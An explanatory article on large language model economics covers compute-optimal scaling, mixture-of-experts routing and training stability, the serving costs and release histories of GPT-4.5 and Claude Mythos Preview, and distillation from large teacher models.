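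But a smaller model trained on more text would probably have learned from examples too. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with five examples per question, while GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By the corrected formula, the best model for GPT-3's budget had about 53 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. OpenAI's dataset held only about 500 billion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to train on its text twice or collect more.

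Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 but improved only modestly on its scores. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 87.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with GPT-3's 86.4%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 82.4%, compared with 79.3%. Its more lasting contribution was probably the engineering work by Smith and colleagues, who showed how to combine three ways of dividing training among thousands of GPUs. Developers also need such methods for large models that are trained on enough data for their size.

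DeepMind reused much of Gopher's text and training set-up for Chinchilla, and used Gopher as a comparison. But far less compute was enough to reveal the problem with the old rule. In the 10^21 FLOP comparison, the smaller model performed better, and the two models together used about 0.4% of Gopher's compute.

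## Mixture-of-experts models: from a 2017 idea to a standard design

The oversized models of 2020 to 2022 were dense, so every parameter added to the computation for each token. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of that computation by using only a few of their experts for each token. Google researchers built large mixture-of-experts language models as early as 2017, and by 2021 the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters. But it took until around 2025 for the design to become standard among leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. By then, several groups had fixed its problems one by one.

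### How routing works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many such networks, the experts, and adds a *router*. For each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's internal vector by a table of learned numbers, which gives one score per expert.
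2. It converts the scores into positive weights.
3. It keeps the few experts with the highest weights and ignores the rest.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found that some experts mostly handled punctuation, verbs or proper names. In a multilingual model, they found no experts that specialised in a language.

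DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters than it uses for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers each have one shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts, of which the router selects eight per token. Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters.

| | Stored | Used per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
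| Experts in each layer | 257 | 9 |
| Expert parameters in each layer | 11.3 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Expert parameters in all 58 layers | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| All other parameters | about 15 billion | about 14 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

Doubling the number of experts in DeepSeek-V3 while still picking eight would raise the total to about 1.3 trillion parameters and leave the computation per token almost unchanged. By the six-operations rule, training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much. The chips still have to hold all the experts in memory, because the next token may be routed to any of them.

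### From 137 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters

Researchers had combined expert networks since 1991, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, were the first to get very large gains from using only a few experts at a time. They placed an expert layer between two LSTM layers. In one experiment, they increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping the computation per word roughly constant, which lowered perplexity by 24%. The 4,096-expert model, which had 4.3 billion parameters, also beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, and they thought a trillion parameters should be possible with more hardware.

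In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues applied the idea to transformers and trained a 600-billion-parameter model to translate 100 languages into English. Increasing the parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased the training compute only 3.6-fold. The 600-billion-parameter model took four days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. The team's best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

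A year later, in *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) cited Kaplan's scaling laws and hypothesized that the number of parameters matters independently of the amount of computation. They simplified routing by sending each token to a single expert, and built two giant models to compare with T5-XXL, a dense Google model.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per text sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
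| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.043 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |

Switch-C reached a given pretraining loss four times as fast as T5-XXL with the same computing budget, so by that measure alone the method was ready.

### Experts that go unused

The oldest problem with mixture-of-experts models is that the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the chosen experts get more training, improve faster and are then sent even more tokens. The other experts learn little but still take up memory. Since different chips hold different experts, most chips also sit idle until the busy ones finish.

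Lepikhin and colleagues set a limit on how many tokens an expert could accept from each batch. When a token's chosen experts were full, the token skipped the layer. Developers combined such limits with a *load-balancing loss*, a penalty added to the prediction loss during training. The Switch Transformer's version is:

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens sent to an expert, and P is the average weight the router gives that expert. With four experts, the part after α equals 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it puts all its weight on one. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01 and found that typically less than 1% of tokens had to skip a layer.

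The penalty pushes the router away from the best expert for a token whenever that expert is popular. This makes the model worse at predicting text if the penalty is strong, but a weak penalty leaves the load uneven.

### Training runs that broke down

Large sparse models also had sudden jumps in loss, and some runs never recovered. One cause was rounding. Developers save time by using a coarse 16-bit number format, in which the rounding error grows with the size of the number. Converting scores to weights uses exponentials, which turn a small error into a large one. Zoph and colleagues give an example with eleven scores, ten equal to 128 and one equal to 128.5. The format rounds 128.5 down to 128, which reduces the weight of the top choice from 0.142 to 0.091.

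Fedus and colleagues partly fixed this instability by using higher numerical precision for the router alone and smaller initial parameter values. These changes were enough for the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch-C to train without trouble. Switch-XXL, which does seven times as much computation per sequence, was still unstable at times, and the team did not finish its planned run.

The instability was hard to study because small models rarely showed it and large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Zoph and colleagues chose a medium-sized model whose training failed about a third of the time, and tested a series of remedies on it.

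| Change | Stable runs | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 of 6 | 1.755 |
| Simpler feed-forward layers | 3 of 3 | 1.849 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 3 of 3 | 1.822 |
| Tight limit on each parameter update | 3 of 3 | 4.206 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1.741 |

The *router z-loss* is another penalty. For each token, it sums the exponentials of the router's scores, takes the logarithm of that sum, and squares it. The results are then averaged over the batch. Larger scores increase the penalty, so training keeps the scores small, where rounding does less harm. The z-loss was the only remedy in the table that did not make the model worse.

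Three stable runs are weak evidence, since a model that fails one time in three would still have about a 30% chance of three stable runs in a row. Later results are more convincing. The z-loss let Zoph and colleagues train a much larger model, and *OLMoE* (2024) describes a separate test in which the z-loss reduced spikes and lowered the loss while slowing training by about 2%.

### More parameters than the tasks could use

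In 2021 developers usually judged a language model after fine-tuning it on particular tasks, and the giant Switch models did worse than hoped by this measure. Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 89.3 for T5-XXL, although Switch-XXL had been trained on only about half as much text. The larger Switch-C answered 87.7% of questions correctly on SQuAD, a reading test, against 89.6% for Switch-XXL. The giant models did better on tests of factual knowledge, which suggests that extra experts help a model store facts more than they help it reason.

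Zoph and colleagues traced much of the weakness to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning the general pattern. They compared a sparse and a dense model with equal computation per token on a wide range of tasks. The sparse model did worse on only the two smallest tasks, which had about 250 training examples each. It also needed smaller batches and a higher learning rate than the dense model. Using settings from dense models could remove nearly all of its advantage.

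Adding experts had diminishing returns. In the Switch experiments, moving from a dense model with 223 million parameters to a sparse one with 1.1 billion lowered the loss by 0.131, while moving from 7.4 billion to 14.7 billion lowered it by only 0.005 and doubled the memory needed. Distilling the sparse models into dense ones a twentieth of the size or less preserved only about 30% of the gain.

Zoph and colleagues therefore designed a model with fewer parameters that did more computation, writing that they wanted to temper the earlier work's "over-exuberance for scale". Their ST-MoE-32B had 269 billion parameters, about a sixth of Switch-C's total, but did 23 times as much computation per sequence. It scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, just above the previous record of 90.9.

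### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2

DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to eight of 256 small experts per layer, whereas ST-MoE-32B used two of 64 large ones. DeepSeek-V3's design allows vastly more combinations of experts, so the model can fit its computation more closely to each token.

DeepSeek also changed how it balances the load, by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the load-balancing loss with this method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2, but most results improved.

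The advantage seems to come from balancing over a whole batch, which lets an expert take most of the tokens in one text if it gets few in others. DeepSeek found that an ordinary penalty worked just as well when computed over the batch. Both methods gave a 1-billion-parameter model a loss of 2.253, compared with 2.258 for a penalty computed on each text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak penalty of the older kind, so the model still has a balancing loss.

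DeepSeek reported no unrecoverable loss spikes and no skipped tokens in the whole training run. In its own tests, the base model beat Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model, on most benchmarks with an eleventh of the active parameters. Llama was slightly better at predicting a standard collection of text. The two companies trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

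Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, with 384 experts per layer. Moonshot trained it with MuonClip, a modified version of Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. At this scale, Muon could make the scores inside the network's attention layers grow out of control. MuonClip shrinks the parameters that produce these scores if the scores pass a set limit after an update. With this change, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The fix can also help dense models because the problem was in attention, not in the router.

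### How common the design is in 2026

Mixture-of-experts models now dominate the top end of open-weight AI, although no complete count exists. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses the design, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and three of its successors as mixture-of-experts models with a trillion parameters each. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an unrelated family of open models, reports a flagship with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active.

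For the two Google models in the next table, the active figure is the approximate size of a dense model that uses the same amount of computation.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch-C (2021) | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 billion | 1,000 |
| ST-MoE-32B (2022) | 269 billion | 32 billion | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
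| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| K2-Horizon flagship (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

V4-Pro is as large as Switch-C but does about 30 times as much computation per token. No recent model in the table comes close to Switch-C's ratio of size to computation.

Dense models are still used at smaller sizes, where memory matters more. Four of the six K2-Horizon models are dense. The same developers trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, 4 billion of them active, on the same data. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. So for roughly equal memory, a developer can cut the computation to about a seventh and lose little performance.

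### Why adoption took so long

Fedus and colleagues argued in 2021 that sparse models were not widely used because they were complicated, hard to train and slowed by communication between chips, and because dense models were improving so quickly that few people felt a need for anything else.

In the early years, hardware and software were the main obstacles to mixture-of-experts models. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues blamed the modest results of earlier attempts partly on GPUs, which are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program, and on the slow connections between them. GShard needed a new compiler extension to spread one model over thousands of chips. By 2020 Google had largely solved these problems for its own chips, but in 2024 DeepSeek still found that its chips would spend about as much time exchanging tokens as computing. It had to write its own communication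 code, restrict each token to four machines, and schedule the work so that the chips communicated and computed at the same time.

The training recipe was probably the main obstacle from 2020 to 2022, when instability and weak fine-tuning were still unsolved. But it was already good enough for some purposes. GLaM, a Google mixture-of-experts model from 2021, matched GPT-3 on tasks with one example in the prompt, using a third of the energy for training. Overfitting to a dataset of 250 examples also mattered less once developers began fine-tuning general assistants on large collections, such as the 1.5 million examples used for DeepSeek-V3.

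The need for mixture-of-experts models grew with the number of users. Each DeepSeek-V3 expert receives on average one token in 32, so the system must process about 8,000 tokens at once to give each expert 256. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text has 320 GPUs, and it keeps extra copies of the busiest experts. A popular service has enough traffic to fill such a system, but a research group in 2021 did not. Closed developers rarely publish their designs, so some may have switched to mixture-of-experts models earlier than the open models suggest.

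Scaling up exposed faults that small experiments had missed, and it overturned some of their conclusions. Fedus and colleagues had recommended one expert per token, but at eight times the scale Zoph and colleagues found a small benefit from using more. A team that refined the method only on small models would have kept the slightly worse setting and never seen the instability.

The jump to 1.6 trillion parameters contributed less to this than its size suggests. Switch-C, the model of that size, trained stably, and the instability appeared in a model with a quarter of the parameters but more computation per token. Zoph and colleagues then found the remedy on a much smaller model. Switch-C used too much memory and was premature to deploy, but the mistake took fairly little computation, only a seventh of T5-XXL's on each sequence.

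## GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview: two models that were costly to run

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are practical to serve despite their size because each token uses only a few per cent of their parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a model that was much harder to offer. OpenAI began selling GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and told developers less than seven weeks later that it would remove the model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but by June it was selling the public a model of the same class at less than half the price.

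### GPT-4.5's release and withdrawal

GPT-4.5 came from the paradigm behind the original ChatGPT, in which each new model got far more pretraining than the last. It answered without first writing out a chain of thought. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that two former employees said OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a large enough improvement across the board.

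Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 30 times and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. Willison had GPT-4.5 summarise a web discussion of about 26,000 tokens. The summary cost $2.11, compared with 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices, and took 154 seconds, at about eight tokens a second. OpenAI was also short of chips at launch, so it gave the model to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan first and made the others wait at least a week.

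The extra pretraining did improve the model. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 62.5% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. The rate of made-up answers fell from 61.8% to 37.1%. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of request. Karpathy found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to pinpoint. When he asked the public to choose between answers from the two models, GPT-4o won four of five rounds.

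On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would end developers' access to GPT-4.5 three months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compares several of the company's models, including o1, an early reasoning model. The prices in this table are per million tokens.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input price | $2.50 | $75 | $2 | $15 |
| Output price | $10 | $150 | $8 | $60 |
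| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 74.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.0% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 75.7% |
| MultiChallenge (instructions across a conversation) | 27.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 44.9% |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 29.2% | 54.0% | 49.1% | 51.3% |

GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4.5 at fixing software and at mathematics, and its output tokens cost about a nineteenth as much. GPT-4.5 scored a few points higher in science and in following instructions. o1 beat GPT-4.5 on four of the five tests at 40% of its output price, but reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, and customers pay for those too.

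OpenAI's reasons for withdrawing GPT-4.5 changed little between February and April. At launch, the company called it "a very large and compute-intensive model" and said it might not offer it to developers for long, because it had to balance supporting current products with building new ones. In April, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was dropping GPT-4.5 "to prioritize building future models" (*OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*).

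GPT-4.5's coding ability was probably a particular disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster." GPT-4.5 also scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on an independent multi-language coding test cited by Willison (45% versus 48%).

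In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several developers wrote that GPT-4.5 understood complicated requests better than any other model, and some asked OpenAI to raise the price instead of removing it. People who post in such a thread are probably the model's keenest users, but OpenAI's own instruction-following scores partly support their claim. OpenAI did keep the model in ChatGPT for paying customers.

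### The arithmetic of serving a very large model

A higher price might not have solved OpenAI's problem, because much of the cost of serving a very large model doesn't depend on how many people use it. The chips must hold all the model's parameters in fast memory even to answer one question.

Take a hypothetical model with 8 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. It needs 8 terabytes of memory. An H100, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes:

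8,000 / 640 = 12.5

One copy of the model therefore takes 13 servers, or 104 chips. In practice it would need more, because each conversation also takes up memory. OpenAI has never said how large GPT-4.5 is. Kahn reports outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, which would fill seven or eight servers at one byte per parameter. Some other guesses are as high as 8 trillion.

Nvidia's next system, the GB200 NVL72, is a rack of 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of memory in total. The whole 8-terabyte model fits in one rack, with about 5 terabytes left for conversations. The rack also joins all 72 chips with fast links, which matter as much as the memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, every token has to travel between chips at each layer to reach its experts. Chips in the same H100 server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers, so a model spread over 13 servers loses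 a lot of time moving data between them. But the GB200 racks were only starting to come into service in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4.5.

Low demand makes a large model even more expensive per token. If each H100 costs $2 an hour to run, the 104 chips cost $208 an hour whether or not they are in use.

| Output tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | $208 |
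| 5 million | $42 |
| 50 million | $4 |

Up to a point, serving many users at once costs little more than serving a few, because the slowest step in generating text is usually reading the model's parameters from memory. The chips can read the parameters once and use them to produce the next token in hundreds of conversations. With only a few users, the chips do nearly as much reading but produce far fewer tokens.

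At GPT-4.5's output price of $150, this hypothetical copy would cover its costs once customers bought about 1.4 million output tokens an hour. Doubling the price would halve that number, but customers would buy less. If they bought less than half as much, the developer would be worse off.

Even a copy that covers its costs may not be the best use of the chips. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues that AI companies should worry most about what else they could do with their chips. The 13 servers in the example could instead run 13 copies of a 500-billion-parameter model, or experiments for the next model. OpenAI's comment about prioritising future models fits this explanation well.

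Slow generation also slows reasoning training. Suppose each attempt at a problem is 20,000 tokens long. At eight tokens a second, the rate in Willison's test, one attempt takes about 42 minutes. If each update waits for a new set of attempts, a run of 1,000 updates would take about 29 days. At 80 tokens a second, it would take about three days. More chips allow more attempts to run in parallel, but they don't make each attempt finish sooner.

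The problem is somewhat smaller than these figures imply. OpenAI could probably run the model faster internally than it did for customers in the busy first hours after launch, and developers can start on the next set of attempts before the last update is finished. But a tenfold difference in speed would still make finding and fixing faults in the training recipe much slower.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

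Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

The public learned about Mythos in March because Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post, the original source of the remark about serving costs. *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* (The Information, 2026) quotes the draft as calling Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve and would be very expensive for customers to use. The draft also said Anthropic would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release." Anthropic hadn't chosen to publish the draft, so it may be more candid than the official announcement.

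That announcement came on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security holes. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in credits.

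Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, and was much more capable. LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, lists Mythos Preview's score on proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad as 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

### Cyber risk or a shortage of chips

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of cyber risk. In the system card, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use the same skills, so the company decided to give defenders a head start. Anthropic added in a footnote that its policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction.

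Critics suspected that Anthropic restricted the release because it lacked chips. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), published in an investor's newsletter on the day of the announcement, argued that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run and that the main constraint was hardware. Thompson supported using Mythos to find security holes but also saw two commercial motives for restricting it. Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and offering Mythos to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee would have made the shortage worse. The restricted release also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers.

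There is good evidence of a shortage. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand. CEO Interviews, a site that summarises interviews with executives, reports that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had not planned for this growth. The largest cloud companies were also buying too little compute to meet demand, despite being on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

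But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers for Mythos Preview by their role in computer security. It could have sold the model to anyone at $125 per million tokens, as OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 at $150, and raised the price until demand fell to what it could serve. Amodei also said holding the model back had hurt Anthropic commercially, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

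Anthropic's later releases are better evidence that the security concern was real. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Both are the same underlying model and sell at the same price of $10 and $50, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When they find one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. If compute had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would have had little reason to withhold the version without these safeguards from the public.

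Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The terms of the launch suggest that supply mattered too. Customers who paid per token got full access at once, but subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they had to buy credits. Anthropic promised to make it a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity.

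Both explanations are probably right, but for different parts of the restriction. Concern about hacking explains why Anthropic chose defenders as its first customers and still limits access to the version with fewer safeguards. The shortage of compute explains the early price and the limits on subscribers. Either problem alone might have delayed a general release. The leaked draft made better efficiency a condition of that release, which shows that Anthropic took the cost seriously before any critic raised it.

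Anthropic later had to suspend access to both models temporarily for an unrelated reason, US export controls. The price has continued to fall. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 version starts at $8 and $40, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost seven months earlier. Anthropic still offers it only to organisations it has vetted.

### Why the two models had different fates

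The two models' output prices were fairly close at launch. They differed more in price relative to the cheaper models each developer was selling.

| Model | Launch | Input price | Output price | Output price relative to a cheaper model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | 15 times GPT-4o |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 | 5 times Opus 4.6 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 | 2 times Opus 4.8 |

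Most customers care more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of a token. Suppose a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 each time it tries to fix software. One attempt would cost $9 with GPT-4.5 and 28 cents with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 also failed more often on SWE-bench Verified. At the success rates from that benchmark, each successful fix would cost about $24 with GPT-4.5 and 51 cents with GPT-4.1, a 46-fold difference.

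Mythos Preview does much better in the same comparison. Its olympiad score was 2.3 times that of Opus 4.6 and its price was five times as high, so with answers of equal length, each point cost roughly twice as much. At Fable 5's price, each point would have cost slightly less than with Opus 4.6. Penn made a similar argument in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, saying that Fable 5 gives customers a "lower overall cost per task" even though its tokens cost twice as much as those of Opus 4.8. This is a seller's claim, and it holds only for tasks on which cheaper models often fail or use many more tokens.

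The price of tokens hardly matters for the longest tasks. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. At typical engineers' salaries, that much of a team's time costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. GPT-4.5 had no comparable use, because its advantages were in conversation, writing and factual knowledge, where users may appreciate a better answer but it rarely saves them months of work.

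Much of this gap in usefulness probably comes from post-training. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 without reasoning training and wrote that models like it would later become a stronger foundation for reasoning. It never released a reasoning version under that name, so outsiders can't tell how good one would have been. Mythos Preview had what Anthropic calls substantial post-training, and it could carry out long tasks on its own. GPT-4.5 might have been far more useful with similar training. But that training would have been slow on the hardware of early 2025, as the speed calculation above suggests, and the methods for training models to reason were still new.

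Anthropic released Mythos 14 months after GPT-4.5 came out, when hardware had improved and systems that join many chips with fast links were more common. Even without changes to the model, GPT-4.5 would have been easier to serve in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic can also choose from a wider range of hardware than most developers. Willison, summarising a video Anthropic made for investors, notes that the company trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

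Refinement is harder to measure. Anthropic cut the price by 60% in two months and describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. This fits the promise in the draft to make the model more efficient. Anthropic also says Fable 5 needs fewer tokens for a given task than earlier Claude models, which makes each answer cost less even at the same cost per token.

However, the cost may not have fallen as much as the price. Anthropic may have set the Preview's price high to discourage waste while chips were scarce, and it may have accepted a smaller profit on Fable 5. The newer model could also be smaller, but Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts.

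The evidence therefore doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributed, but usefulness seems to have mattered most. Some customers had a strong reason to use Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, when Anthropic was still calling it too expensive for general release. Better hardware and a cheaper recipe then let the company offer the same class of model to many more people. GPT-4.5 was released before either improvement, and for most commercial work it competed with cheaper models that were nearly as good or better.

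In an interview quoted by Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a developer should experiment until it is confident in its algorithms, and only then spend heavily on a large run. GPT-4.5 shows that a successful pretraining run can still produce a poor product if the hardware and post-training are not ready. The model did learn more than its predecessors, so its pretraining was not necessarily a mistake by Douglas's standard.

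### How an unreleased model can pay off through distillation

A model that is too expensive to serve can still be valuable to its developer for training smaller models, a process called distillation. The large model can write example answers for the smaller one to imitate, or grade the smaller model's own answers. It can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which give the smaller model more information than the correct token alone because they show which other tokens were plausible.

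Using a very expensive model to write training examples can be cheap compared with serving it to the public, because it has to write each example only once. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. If each were 2,000 tokens long, the set would contain 3 billion tokens and cost $450,000 to generate at GPT-4.5's full output price. That is about 0.2% of the rough $200 million estimate for GPT-4.5's pretraining.

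Using the teacher throughout pretraining, however, can take more computation than training the student. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one called Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a paper that collects Meta's statements, gives Behemoth 288 billion active and nearly 2 trillion total parameters, and notes that Meta was still training it at the time. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters. By the rules of thumb given earlier, running Behemoth as the teacher would take about 5.8 × 10^11 operations per token, more than five times the 1.0 × 10^11 needed to train Maverick, the student, on that token.

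Meta avoided most of this expense with a method it calls codistillation. Behemoth had to make a prediction for every token of its own training text anyway, and Meta reused those predictions to train the smaller models. Meta says, in an announcement quoted in Capacity Media's *Meet Meta’s Llama 4*, that these predictions covered most of the smaller models' training data and that it ran Behemoth separately only for additional text.

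Reusing the teacher's predictions lets distillation save compute overall much sooner. Suppose Meta trained a 17-billion-active-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens and served it instead of the teacher, Behemoth. Each token served would take about 5.4 × 10^11 fewer operations. With reused predictions, the savings would offset the compute used to train the student after about 4 trillion tokens served. If Meta had to run Behemoth separately over all the training text, this would take 25 trillion. The calculation ignores any loss of quality, though students usually perform worse than their teachers.

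Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, says the company abandoned it because it performed poorly, but the source is one researcher's personal notes. Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks. A forum discussion, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, estimates that training Behemoth took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some 30% more than Meta's largest earlier model. Lockwood considers the Llama 4 family a failure. If that is right, having a teacher as large as Behemoth was not enough to make the smaller models succeed.

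The best-known story of a company using a model privately to train another is about Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had announced but never released. In December 2024, *Scaling Laws*, an article by Patel, Nishball and colleagues published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. Instead of selling it, the article said, Anthropic used it to generate training data and judge answers for a new version of the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet reportedly improved a great deal while costing about the same to serve, which left little reason to sell Opus. The article names no source for this account.

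Amodei denied at least part of the Opus rumour a month later, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not used any larger or costlier model in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the rumour. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months earlier, in roughly the first four months of 2024. That fits the original Sonnet, released in June 2024, better than the October version that SemiAnalysis wrote about. The denial may cover both versions, but its wording is ambiguous.

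Many users called the October version Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and OpenAI reportedly found it better than GPT-4.5 at coding. If SemiAnalysis is right, Anthropic got more from a large model it didn't release than OpenAI did from selling GPT-4.5. But Amodei's denial is the only first-hand statement on the matter, so the story is weak evidence for the value of distillation. In the same essay, he said more generally that AI companies sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one attempt.

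OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 as a teacher too. When it announced the model's withdrawal, it promised to carry GPT-4.5's creativity, humour and writing quality into future models. It didn't say how, but distillation would be an obvious method. OpenAI had already done the reverse, training GPT-4.5 partly on data from smaller models to make it easier to direct and better at conversation.

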